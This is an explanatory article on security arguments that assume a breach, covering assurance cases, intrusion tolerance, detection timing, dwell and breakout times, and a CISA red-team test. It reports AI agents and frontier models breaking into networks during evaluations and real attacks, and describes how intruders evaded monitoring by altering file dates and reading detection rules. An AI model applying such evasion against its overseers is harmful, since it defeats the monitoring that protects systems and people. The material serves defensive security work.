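# Security arguments that assume a breach: detection, containment, recovery and limits on damage

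## Why some security arguments start from a breach

People who build or run computer systems often have to convince a regulator, a customer or their own management, for example, that a system is secure enough to use. Most argue that attackers will not get in. Some instead accept that an attacker will take over part of the system, and argue that staff will notice the intrusion, contain it and repair the damage, and that the harm will stay below a stated limit. This is an *assume-compromise argument*. It comes from security engineering and from the study of dependable systems, where engineers had long designed machines to keep working after a part failed.

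A *compromise*, or breach, happens when an attacker gains control of a component or obtains the credentials used to control it. A *credential* is something a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a one-time code from a phone. An attacker with a valid credential does not need to break in, because the system accepts commands from anyone who holds one.

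The first machine an attacker captures is seldom the one they want, so they use it to reach others. Security engineers call this *lateral movement*. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Italy's national cybersecurity agency observed recent attacks by a team of six AI agents (programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal). Once the agents had captured one machine, they used it to reach systems with no direct connection to the internet, and they compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

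### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The practice began with safety cases, which car and aircraft makers have written for many years and which ISO 26262 makes mandatory for road vehicles. A newer standard, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for carmakers to write security cases too. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, describes the purpose of a security case as showing that a product is "acceptably secure", and points out that people can read that phrase in different ways. The writers of a case therefore have to state what level of security they are aiming at and who set it.

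A clinic keeps patient records on one server, and its engineers write down a *claim* that no outsider can read them. Their *evidence* is a list of installed updates and a report from hired testers who tried to break in and failed. Their *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim: an outsider can reach the records only through the login page, the page requires a password and a one-time code, and the testers could not get past it. The argument also depends on *assumptions*, which the engineers take as true without offering evidence. They assume that staff do not give their codes away and that the company behind the server software ships no malicious updates.

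A critic can challenge any of these parts. The test report may be a year old, or the argument may leave out a second way in, such as a maintenance connection. Managing the evidence is also difficult. Mohamad found that safety-critical companies mostly develop security evidence team by team, with no framework for the whole organisation, and that the difficulties were more organisational than technical.

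The clinic's claim is a *prevention claim*: it states that a given part will not be compromised.

### Why nobody can guarantee prevention

A claim that a system prevents breaches must hold for every route into it, including routes nobody has thought of, because an attacker needs only one. In *Practical Architectures for Survivable Systems and Networks*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Neumann (2000) called security a "weak-link" phenomenon because attackers can defeat it in many ways.

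Testing gives only limited assurance that a defense will stop future attacks. *Organically Assured & Survivable Information Systems* (Lala, 2003) describes protective software that wraps around an email program and watches for malicious attachments and scripts. The software detected all 13 attacks in its trial. But software that misses one attack in five would still detect all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8 to the power of 13 is 0.055). This calculation also assumes that the 13 were a random sample of future attacks, whereas real attackers keep trying until something works.

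The most familiar obstacle is the flaw that nobody has found yet. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, October. Many of these would have been useless to an attacker. But an engineer who certified in September that a Linux server had no known flaws could have been right even if the server contained hundreds of unknown ones.

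Careful design does not remove the problem either. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and another, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all eleven of its runs that finished. An older model failed every time. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. A misconfiguration also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. This weakens the test as a measure of the models' skill, but it also illustrates the trouble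 with prevention claims, because specialists who designed the network carefully still left it more open than they knew.

Other routes need no software flaw. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The clinic's testers could examine the login page for a month without finding out that a nurse uses the same password on a shopping site.

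An insider, such as a records clerk with a grudge, already has a valid credential. The clinic's claim covers only outsiders, so an attack by the clerk would not contradict it. To extend the claim to everyone, the engineers would need evidence about what their colleagues will want to do next year. Suppliers raise a similar difficulty. If an attacker compromises the company that writes the server software, malicious code can reach the clinic as a genuine update, and the clinic's engineers cannot inspect that company's defences themselves. They therefore include the supplier's good conduct in the case as an assumption, as they did with the staff's care with passwords.

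### From keeping intruders out to working around them

Engineers in fault-tolerant computing already had methods for keeping a system working when a part broke, such as running the same task on several machines and accepting the majority's answer. In the 1980s researchers began to ask whether these methods would also work when an attacker controlled a part, which led to the field of *intrusion tolerance*. Researchers had to adapt the methods because an attacker, unlike an accident, can choose a target.

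By 2000 the US military was paying for this work under several names. Neumann called it *survivability*, a system's ability to keep meeting its critical requirements under adverse conditions. He insisted that the word means little until the designer lists the adversities the system has to withstand. The aim was to make the whole system trustworthy despite untrustworthy components.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called OASIS on the same problem. By April 2003 it had started 39 projects, 25 of which were still active. Jaynarayan Lala, who managed it, divided the history of computer security into three generations. The first tried to keep intruders out with access controls and cryptography. Intrusions happened anyway, so the second added firewalls and intrusion detection to spot them and limit the damage. Some attacks would still succeed, so the third was to tolerate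 them through redundancy, diversity and deception. SRI's *Dependable Intrusion Tolerance (DIT)*, the outline of one OASIS project, argued that even systems built at great cost still contained faults and that "bulletproof" systems were unattainable. It said designers should aim for systems that diagnose and repair themselves while still serving users, more slowly if need be.

Another project, at Cornell University, built a certificate authority, a service that signs digital identity documents for other computers. Anyone who steals such a service's signing key can forge identities. To tolerate an attack, the Cornell researchers spread the power to sign across several servers, so that an attacker who captured one could not sign alone. A later project, DPASA, combined several OASIS techniques in one military system.

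Intrusion tolerance began with the same gap in its evidence as the older approach of keeping intruders out. Lala acknowledged that researchers could not quantify how well protective measures worked. They also found it difficult to characterise how well detection systems would catch novel attacks, and they had no way to measure the benefit of new responses, either against each other or in absolute terms.

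The OASIS researchers still relied on some parts that had to work. A group at Princeton worked on *proof-carrying code*, a technique that George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University had introduced in 1996. A program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a safety policy, and a checker on the receiving machine verifies the proof before the program runs. The receiver doesn't have to trust the program's author, only the checker and whatever the checker relies on. The group judged its progress by how little code the receiver had to trust. Its goal was 4,000 lines, and it got down to 3,000.

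In the 2010s the idea spread through the security industry as the slogan "assume breach". The slogan is looser than the research behind it. The Cornell design explicitly assumed that the attacker would not hold too many servers at once, but a company can adopt "assume breach" without writing down which breach it assumes or how much harm it would accept. Governments now give similar advice. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, tells organisations to assume "that they will be compromised", because AI helps attackers find unknown flaws and shortens the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation.

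### A medical records service

An invented example helps show what such an argument has to contain. A company runs a medical records service for clinics and hospitals. It holds 1,000,000 patient records in 20 compartments of 50,000, each with its own database and credentials, so that the software serving one compartment cannot open another. A single *sign-in service* checks the identity of every user and machine and confirms it to all 20 compartments. Monitoring software logs requests for records and alerts the staff on duty when a pattern looks wrong. The company copies all the records to a backup every night.

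If the company relied on prevention alone, it would have to claim that no attacker will ever read a record, and one unknown flaw in one compartment would be enough to make that claim false. If its engineers instead assume that an attacker will breach one compartment, they can try to argue that the breach exposes at most 50,000 records, or 5% of the total. They have some hope of supporting this more modest claim.

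### Why prevention still matters

The company still has to work to keep attackers out. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, describes a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said that good practice, modern approaches such as zero trust (checking every request against policy, wherever on the network it comes from) and diligent technical controls can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new. The same article describes an AI agent that took 90 minutes to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina through an SQL injection, a decades-old type of flaw in which a website passes text from a visitor to its database as a command.

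The NCSC could describe only the attacks it had seen, and those are easy to detect. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's remark that current tools are noisy and its warning that future ones may put stealth first. The result from the simulated network came a week later. AI models had broken into it, although its designers had followed many recommended practices. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The agency still stood by its advice on prevention. According to KBY Technologies, its first recommendation was to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and it cautioned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

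Defences that stop nearly everything still let some attacks through, which matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If the records company stops 99% of attempts and faces 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Stopping 99.9% reduces that chance to about 10%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, since a hundred copies of one attack will mostly fail for the same reason. Even so, the company should expect a breach sooner or later, though better prevention can delay it for a long time. That delay has value even when the limit on damage holds, because losing 50,000 records once in ten years is much less harmful than losing 50,000 every year.

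Engineers who accept that a compartment may be lost still need a prevention claim for the sign-in service. An attacker who controls that service can pose as any user to any compartment, so the walls between the 20 compartments no longer protect anything and all 1,000,000 records are within reach. This makes the sign-in service a *trusted part*, a component that must behave correctly for the argument to hold. Arguing that it will not be breached raises every difficulty that the clinic's engineers had in defending their one server.

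## What the argument grants and what it claims instead

The records company's engineers want to show that a breach of one compartment exposes at most 50,000 records. Written out in full, an assume-compromise argument for their system has five premises:

1. An attacker may take over certain named parts, and gains certain named powers by doing so.
2. Staff or software will detect the takeover in time.
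3. The attacker cannot spread past a stated boundary.
4. Staff can restore the system to a sound state.
5. The harm done in the meantime stays below a stated limit.

The conclusion is that the system is acceptable.

For the records company, the argument might run like this. An attacker controls one compartment's database and credentials, and can read, change or delete any record in it. The monitoring software alerts the staff on duty within an hour. The compartment's credentials open no other compartment. Staff rebuild the compartment from the latest backup, and clinics re-enter whatever they have changed since. At most 50,000 records leak. The last step is to conclude that a leak of this size is acceptable. Engineers cannot derive that from the design, so the company's board or a regulator has to have decided it.

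The argument needs different premises for different harms. The limit of 50,000 leaked records depends only on containment. It holds even if nobody notices the attacker, because one compartment contains no more than that. To promise a limit of 5,000, the company would also need detection. An attacker who copies 100 records a minute reaches 5,000 in 50 minutes, so an alert after an hour would come too late. Restoring from a backup helps with deleted or altered records but not with leaked ones, because someone else still has the copies.

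In *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability* (2015), Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote part of such an argument for a model of a power grid with 32 substations. They began with the claim that the grid meets its critical reliability requirements, and found it too general to defend once they took cyberattacks into account. So they narrowed it to a named set of "design basis attacks" and analysed one, an attack through a substation's firewall. They also specified that the grid may lose no more than 20% of its nominal capacity and that each consumer must have power at least 99% of the time.

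They applied the 99% to each consumer separately because the average would still be 99% if one consumer in a hundred never had power and the rest always did. They supported both limits with simulations that each covered ten years of operation. Writing the case also exposed a weakness in their model, which treated demand for power as constant. They acknowledged that the result holds only for the attacks on the list.

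### How much the engineers concede

The conclusion depends heavily on what the engineers grant in the first premise. Suppose the company grants only that an attacker may take over compartment 7, because an old clinic program connects to it. The engineers then need evidence only about the walls around compartment 7. They can conclude that a breach there exposes at most 50,000 records, but this conclusion doesn't cover an attacker who gets into compartment 12.

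If the company grants a breach of *any one* compartment, the limit is the same but the attacker chooses the compartment, so the walls must hold for all 20. One forgotten administrator password that opens two compartments makes the claim false. Granting a breach of any one *part* goes much further, since the sign-in service is a part too. With this design the company cannot limit the harm from a breach of that service, so it cannot make the claim. Someone summarising the argument for a customer can easily write "any one part" instead of "any one compartment".

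Designers often write *f* for the number of parts they are prepared to lose. If the engineers assume an attacker has captured any three of the company's 20 compartments, the limit rises to 150,000 records. They must then consider 1,140 possible sets of three, and also check whether captured compartments can do together what none could do alone, for example by combining pieces of a key.

The number also needs a time period. If staff always clean up one compartment before the attacker takes the next, only one is breached at any moment, and the company's service may survive dozens of breaches. But the leaks accumulate, so twenty such breaches, one in each compartment, would expose every record. Simultaneous breaches can also overwhelm recovery. A response team that can rebuild one compartment a day may cope with three breaches spread over a year but fail if all three come on one night.

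A system may suffer more faults than its designers planned for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss a system built to withstand two faults because experience suggests that this is enough. They describe two ways to record the remaining doubt. The engineers can add an assumption that no more than two faults will occur and attach a probability to it, or they can leave open, in the case, the objection that the argument does not cover a third fault. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the open objection because it makes the concern more explicit.

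The probability is harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. Suppose each of the 20 compartments independently has a 1% chance of being breached in a given year. The chance of three or more breaches is then about 0.1%. Records of past failures might justify such a figure for failing sensors. But an attacker who breaches one compartment learns something about how to breach the others. In the extreme case, one flaw in their common software opens all 20, and the chance of losing every compartment is 1%, the same as the chance of losing one.

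### Attitude, threat model, premise and test

People use "assume compromise" and "assume breach" to mean at least four different things. One is an attitude. Staff who have it keep reading the logs when nothing seems wrong, and they phone a colleague before acting on an odd request from that colleague's account. This is a good habit, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the system.

The assumption of a breach can also be a threat model, which is a description of the attackers a designer has in mind and what they can do. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way. The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, assumes that a skilled attacker will get in and stay for a long time. Defenders may never be certain that they have removed the attacker, who may also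 return. These assumptions describe the attacker and leave open whether any particular system would cope.

The phrase has to be more exact when it is used as a premise, because a conclusion depends on it. "Attackers will get in somewhere" is enough to motivate a design, but the limit of 50,000 records follows only from a statement of which parts the attacker controls and which they don't.

Finally, assuming a breach can be a way of testing. The company gives hired testers a working login inside compartment 7 and watches how far they get. Starting inside saves the time they would have spent breaking in, and it tests the internal walls even if the outer ones are strong. If the testers are still stuck in compartment 7 after two weeks, the company has evidence that containment works, though only from that starting point and against people of that skill.

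### Accidents and accepted risks

Ross and colleagues give an example of a technique meant for accidents that has to change when the threat is an attacker. Safety engineers often protect critical software with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents of a file. If the file is corrupted by accident, the number will almost certainly no longer match. But an attacker can alter the file and recalculate the number, or craft the alteration so that the old number still matches. They therefore call for cryptographic checksums with a digital signature, which an attacker cannot forge without the signing key. The engineers then have to keep that key from the attacker, which they did not have to do when protecting only against accidents.

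Backups also need to be planned with an attacker in mind. A spare server protects against a fire in the main building, but an attacker may attack the spare first, and malware that works on the main server will also work on an identical copy. Engineers who plan for storms and equipment failures generally assume that somebody will notice the disruption, but an intruder may stay hidden for months or make the damage look like a user's mistake.

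A company can also accept a risk without claiming anything about detection or containment. The managers of the records company could write that an attacker might steal all 1,000,000 records, but that they think this is unlikely and accept the risk. They would need the authority to make that decision.

Averages can hide the difference. Risk assessors commonly multiply the likelihood of an event by the harm it would do. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing 1,000,000 records and a 1-in-50 yearly chance of losing 50,000 both average 1,000 records a year. But the company can promise its patients a limit of 50,000 records per breach only if its compartments hold.

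Any argument that assumes a compromise still requires people to agree to the limit on damage and to decide that the remaining doubts about the premises are small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to make these decisions consciously and record them in the assurance case. They also warn that minor doubts accumulate, so ten of one kind might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

### SRI's intrusion-tolerant web server

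SRI's DIT project built a web server that was meant to keep working during a break-in. *Design Assurance Arguments for Intrusion Tolerance* (Dawson, Levy and colleagues, 2002) uses it to show how designers could write down their case that such a system will work. At each level, from the overall architecture to the code, the designers state what a part must do, describe the part, explain why it will meet that requirement, and list their assumptions. Assumptions at one level often become requirements at the level below. A reader can trace each assumption down until they find evidence for it or see that the designers are taking it for granted.

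Commercial web server software is complex and tends to contain security flaws, but different programs on different operating systems have different flaws, so DIT uses several different commercial servers. A *proxy* receives each visitor's request, passes it to a number of the servers and compares their answers. If enough of them agree, the proxy sends that answer to the visitor. An attacker who has captured one server can make it return a false page, but the healthy servers outvote it. An intrusion detection system watches the private network that connects the machines. When it detects a misbehaving server, it reboots that server from read-only media, which an attacker cannot alter over the network.

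Dawson and colleagues therefore grant that an attacker may take over a minority of the ordinary servers. They claim that visitors will still get the right pages, which concerns integrity and availability. They put little emphasis on confidentiality. Voting would not have helped much with it, because if every server can produce a secret page, an attacker needs to capture only one to read it.

Once they had written down the architecture, Dawson and colleagues could see what it needed:

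- A majority of the servers work properly at any one time.
- The proxy's rules for comparing answers lead it to serve correct content.
- Attackers are very unlikely to compromise the proxy.

The assumption about the majority includes a prevention claim, since with five servers an attacker must never control three at once. The servers share an Ethernet network, so a captured one might attack the others. Dawson and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to succeed if the system restricts traffic between servers and detects and reboots captured ones. The assumption therefore depends partly on the intrusion detection system. A reboot removes the attacker's changes but not the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack can work again until somebody fixes the flaw.

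The assumption about the proxy is purely a claim about prevention, and the paper concedes in a footnote that it is "hard to meet". Visitors see only what the proxy sends them, so an attacker who controls it can serve false pages however many servers are healthy. Dawson and colleagues had some reasons for confidence. The proxy runs a small amount of purpose-written code, which is easier to harden than a commercial web server. A separately written program checks the proxy as it runs to verify that it follows the comparison rules. The programmers also write and compile the code in ways that make common flaws less likely, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. The real system was to have redundant proxies as well, but some mechanism must then decide which proxy's answer reaches the visitor, and the designers need to justify trusting that mechanism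 too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the proxy. Suppose that at any given moment an attacker has a 10% chance of holding each of five servers, independently, and a 1% chance of holding the proxy. The chance that the attacker holds three or more servers is about 0.9%. Including the proxy, the attacker has about a 1.8% chance of being able to serve false pages, compared with 10% for a single ordinary server. With seven servers, the chance of false pages falls to about 1.3%. Adding more servers can't bring it below 1%, because the attacker still has a 1% chance of holding the proxy.

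So the designers still need prevention, but mainly for one small machine whose code they wrote themselves, instead of for someone else's large commercial program. That is a considerable improvement if the proxy is harder to break into. Dawson and colleagues sketched an argument that it would be, but did not report any attempts to attack it.

The records company's argument depends on other trusted parts besides the sign-in service. Detection depends on the monitoring software and on logs that an intruder must not be able to edit. Restoration depends on the backup and on every account that has permission to delete it. The damage limit also depends on an assumption that could be wrong. If an analyst once copied records from all 20 compartments into a forgotten reporting database, a breach of that database could expose far more than 50,000 records.

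### NIST's four goals and the evidence for them

In their guide, Ross and colleagues divide the property they seek, *cyber resiliency*, into four goals. *Anticipate* means staying prepared, with plans for attacks, newly discovered flaws and compromised suppliers. *Withstand* means keeping essential functions going during an attack. *Recover* means restoring functions during and after an attack, and *adapt* means changing the system or the way people use it as threats and technology change.

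The goals overlap with the five premises but do not match them. According to the guide, a system can withstand an attack that nobody has detected, and several of the guide's techniques work whether or not the defenders know they have an intruder. For instance, an organisation can refresh its software from a trusted copy every night. The guide also notes that it is hard to decide how far to trust restored functions and data while recovery is under way, a difficulty that the phrase "a sound state" hides. The goal of adapting has no counterpart in the premises, which describe one system facing one breach and can go out of date when the company connects two compartments or attackers find a new method.

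The guide also focuses mainly on keeping an organisation's work going. It allows engineers to sacrifice less important parts to contain an attack, and says that sometimes the best available outcome is to slow the attacker until the organisation has finished its most important task. Delaying an attacker suits a military operation with an end date better than a records service. Ross and colleagues count stolen information as a harm and point out that theft need not disrupt anything. Clinics could go on treating patients normally while an attacker copied their files, so the records company would have to state its limit on leaks separately from its aim of keeping the service running.

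NIST presents the publication as a handbook that organisations can select from and adapt, and spreads its advice on assurance evidence across many chapters. Testing should include simulated attacks, or a demonstration that the system still does its job under attack and other stress. Analysts can also use reports from exercises, past incidents and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. NIST suggests measuring, for example, the time from the first warning to the isolation of a component, the time an attacker needs to move across a system, and the share of restored data that staff have checked for tampering.

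Measurements like these could support particular premises. The isolation time bears on whether detection comes soon enough, and the attacker's travel time bears on containment. But Ross and colleagues note that engineers comparing designs usually take such measurements in models, laboratories or test networks, and seldom in the working system. They also caution that past incidents may predict future ones poorly. An organisation still has to decide what result would be good enough.

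The guide also acknowledges that engineers have only a limited ability to establish that any component is trustworthy. One of its design principles is therefore to limit the need for trust. If fewer components have to be trustworthy, or have to be so for a shorter time, engineers have less to prove and less to guard. Prevention is still one of the guide's eight objectives, and the approach assumes that basic security is already in place. Since money and staff are limited, the guide tells engineers to start with assets that are both critical and shared by many functions, such as identity and access management. At the records company, that is the sign-in service.

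## Detecting an intruder before the harm is done

The second premise of the records company's argument is that staff or software will detect a takeover in time. Whether an hour is soon enough depends on how fast the attacker works. Let *D* be the time from the start of an attack until the defenders notice it, *R* the time they then need to stop it, and *P* the time the attacker needs to do the harm. The defenders succeed only if

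D + R < P

The inequality comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau, who set out the approach in an article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). He was arguing against "fortress mentality", the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out.

One of Schwartau's examples is a robbery at a jeweller's shop. The alarm takes about a second to go off. The police then need 20 seconds to assess the call, 20 more to send a car, and one to four minutes to drive there. The robbers expect the police response to take two minutes. If the shop window gives no protection, that leaves them 121 seconds to fill their bags, and a window that held for longer than that would defeat them. But the police can take as long as four minutes and 40 seconds, and then glass that lasts three minutes is not enough. The calculation also fails if the robbers cut the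 alarm line, so the line is a trusted part of the defence.

Schwartau thought protection could not be measured and advised defenders to concentrate on faster detection and reaction, which they can time. But the inequality still includes *P*, the time that protection holds. A shopkeeper who claims that the police will arrive before the robbers reach the jewels is also claiming that the glass will hold for a certain number of seconds, so the argument still relies on prevention for that long.

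At the records company, *P* depends on what counts as harm. An attacker who holds the credentials for compartment 7 can read a record immediately, so no alarm is fast enough to prevent every leak. For a limit of 5,000 records, *P* is 50 minutes if the attacker copies 100 records a minute, but only five minutes at 1,000 a minute. The attacker controls this rate unless the database caps it, and then the code that enforces the cap becomes another trusted part.

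### Typical times and worst cases

Organisations often summarise their detection times as a median, which is a poor guide to the worst cases. Suppose the company runs ten drills, each using a different method of attack, and staff catch nine of the intruders within ten minutes and the tenth after 30 days. The median is at most ten minutes, well inside the limit. But at 100 records a minute, the tenth intruder would have copied all 50,000 records in the compartment in a little over eight hours. Real attacks also won't be spread evenly across the ten methods. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defences and picks the attack most likely to beat them, will look for the tenth method and use it.

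Showing that failures are rare takes many more drills. To be 95% confident that staff catch at least 99% of intruders in time, the company would need 299 drills in a row without a failure, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Even that result would cover only attacks like the ones in the drills.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because nearly everything it examines is harmless. Suppose the records company's monitoring software examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 2% of alerts are true.

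In general, if *i* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

(i × d) / (i × d + (1 − i) × f)

People who overlook *i* commit the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detection system can be. Changing the two rates in the example shows why:

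| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.002% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Even if the software detects every intrusion, it can misjudge no more than one innocent event in 50,000 if half its alerts are to be real. In the journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warned that so low a rate may sometimes be unattainable.

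False alerts also lengthen *D*. At five minutes each, 1,020 alerts take 85 hours to check, which is a day's work for 11 people. The software may raise an alert within a second, but if nobody opens it until the evening, the attacker has had all day. The company could avoid this wait by letting the software lock accounts automatically, but that would lock out about 1,000 innocent users a day, some of them in the middle of treating a patient.

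Detection is more likely when one intruder causes many events. If all 20 true alerts come from the same attacker, staff need to recognise only one of them. Someone who reads a random tenth of the alerts has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one true alert (1 − 0.9^20), but they may not recognise it, and it may come late in the attack. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, although one attack may evade both.

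The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in companies' security operations centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them were genuine risks. These figures don't describe alerts in general, because they cover one new kind that staff may not yet have learned to filter.

### How long intruders stay hidden

*Dwell time* is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a firm within Google Cloud that organisations call in after a breach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median at 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before but well below the 146 days that SecurityWeek gives for 2015. Still, 14 days is about 400 times the 50 minutes that the records company has to detect an intruder.

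Some intruders stay far longer, with a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers a way back in, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they find such an intruder, they no longer have the records of how the attack began.

Median dwell time also varies with who first reveals the intrusion. In 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. In Mandiant's figures for the previous year, published by Google Cloud, the median was 26 days when an outsider told the victim, ten when the victim found the intrusion, and five when the attacker told the victim. Attackers who announce themselves are usually demanding a ransom, and by then they have generally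 done the damage. These cases lower the median even though the defenders detected nothing.

The largest gap in the data is the intrusions that nobody has found. If defenders eventually discover 60 of 100 intrusions, the median dwell time for those 60 might be 14 days. The median for all 100 would be about the fiftieth-shortest dwell time, which is among the slowest sixth of the discovered cases. Nobody knows what proportion of real intrusions is discovered. The missing cases also make trends hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, but the median would also rise if defenders got better at finding old intrusions.

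### How fast intruders spread

Dwell time bears on *D*, and a measure called *breakout time* has served as a rough guide to *P*. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that introduced it, defines it as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that the average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report to 48 minutes in its 2025 report. CrowdStrike's latest average, for criminal attacks in 2025, is 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

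CrowdStrike used to advise defenders to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and repair the damage in 60. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead". The 60 minutes allowed for repair is now twice the average breakout time.

Criminals have also begun to divide the work. One group breaks in and passes the access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In one case, the second group began working by hand after 70 minutes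 and went on to destroy the victim's backups. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. This advice is sensible for any single alert but hard to follow for a team that receives a thousand a day.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is making attacks faster, although Mandiant did not think that AI was the direct cause of breaches in 2025. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials, spread through a network and steal data from days to minutes, without any new methods of attack. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intrusion in which AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours. Columbus reports that in the attacks on Argentine healthcare organisations, one agent changed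 tactics within 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's logins. Amazon recorded an agent completing a whole attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

Some of these figures make defenders' prospects look worse than they are. Amazon's agent was attacking a *honeypot*, a decoy that defenders set up for attackers to find, so the time shows how fast the agent worked, not how long a defended network would have delayed it. CrowdStrike could watch the agents in its cases because the attackers had left their own tools exposed on the internet, and more careful attackers may behave differently. CrowdStrike also sells products for faster detection. Speed can also make an intruder easier to detect. Meyers estimates that an AI agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person issues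 dozens, which gives monitoring software many more chances to detect the intrusion.

An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws, shows that much of the delay can come after detection. On 21 September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws in its ticketing system, Zammad. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent gained full control within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. The institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as "When, not if".

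Columbus reports the institute's published times: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection made up about 1% of the total, so even instant detection would have left 28 hours until containment. The institute's volunteers had to gather in person, so a company with staff on duty overnight should do better. Even so, the records company's promise of an alert within an hour gives no information about *R*.

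### CISA's test of a federal agency

A *red team*, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can produce better evidence on detection because it knows when it got in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests on government bodies without warning their network defenders. In July 2024 it published an account of a test at a large federal agency.

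The team broke in early in 2023 through the agency's unpatched web server, and separately by sending an employee a deceptive email. It gained control of every account in the agency's Windows network and reached the systems of partner organisations. After meeting its first objectives, it began to imitate less skilled attackers, hoping somebody would notice. It left the system logs in place. After five months, the agency's security staff still did not appear to be investigating, and CISA told them about the intrusion.

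The agency's tools had caught part of the attack. Software on its computers had quarantined several of the red team's programs, including the one that arrived with the email, but staff did not always check those alerts. When a bug in another program caused 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network, but the security team never heard about it. The red team could see the administrators searching and reinstalled its software somewhere else.

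The defenders also relied on things that the red team controlled. They trusted file dates that the team had altered, and they recorded network traffic on machines that the team had already captured. Anyone with access to a compromised computer could read some of the detection rules and choose a method that the rules did not cover. Staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the compromised network. A claim about detection therefore requires prevention claims for the detection rules and the defenders' means of communication, as well as for the logs.

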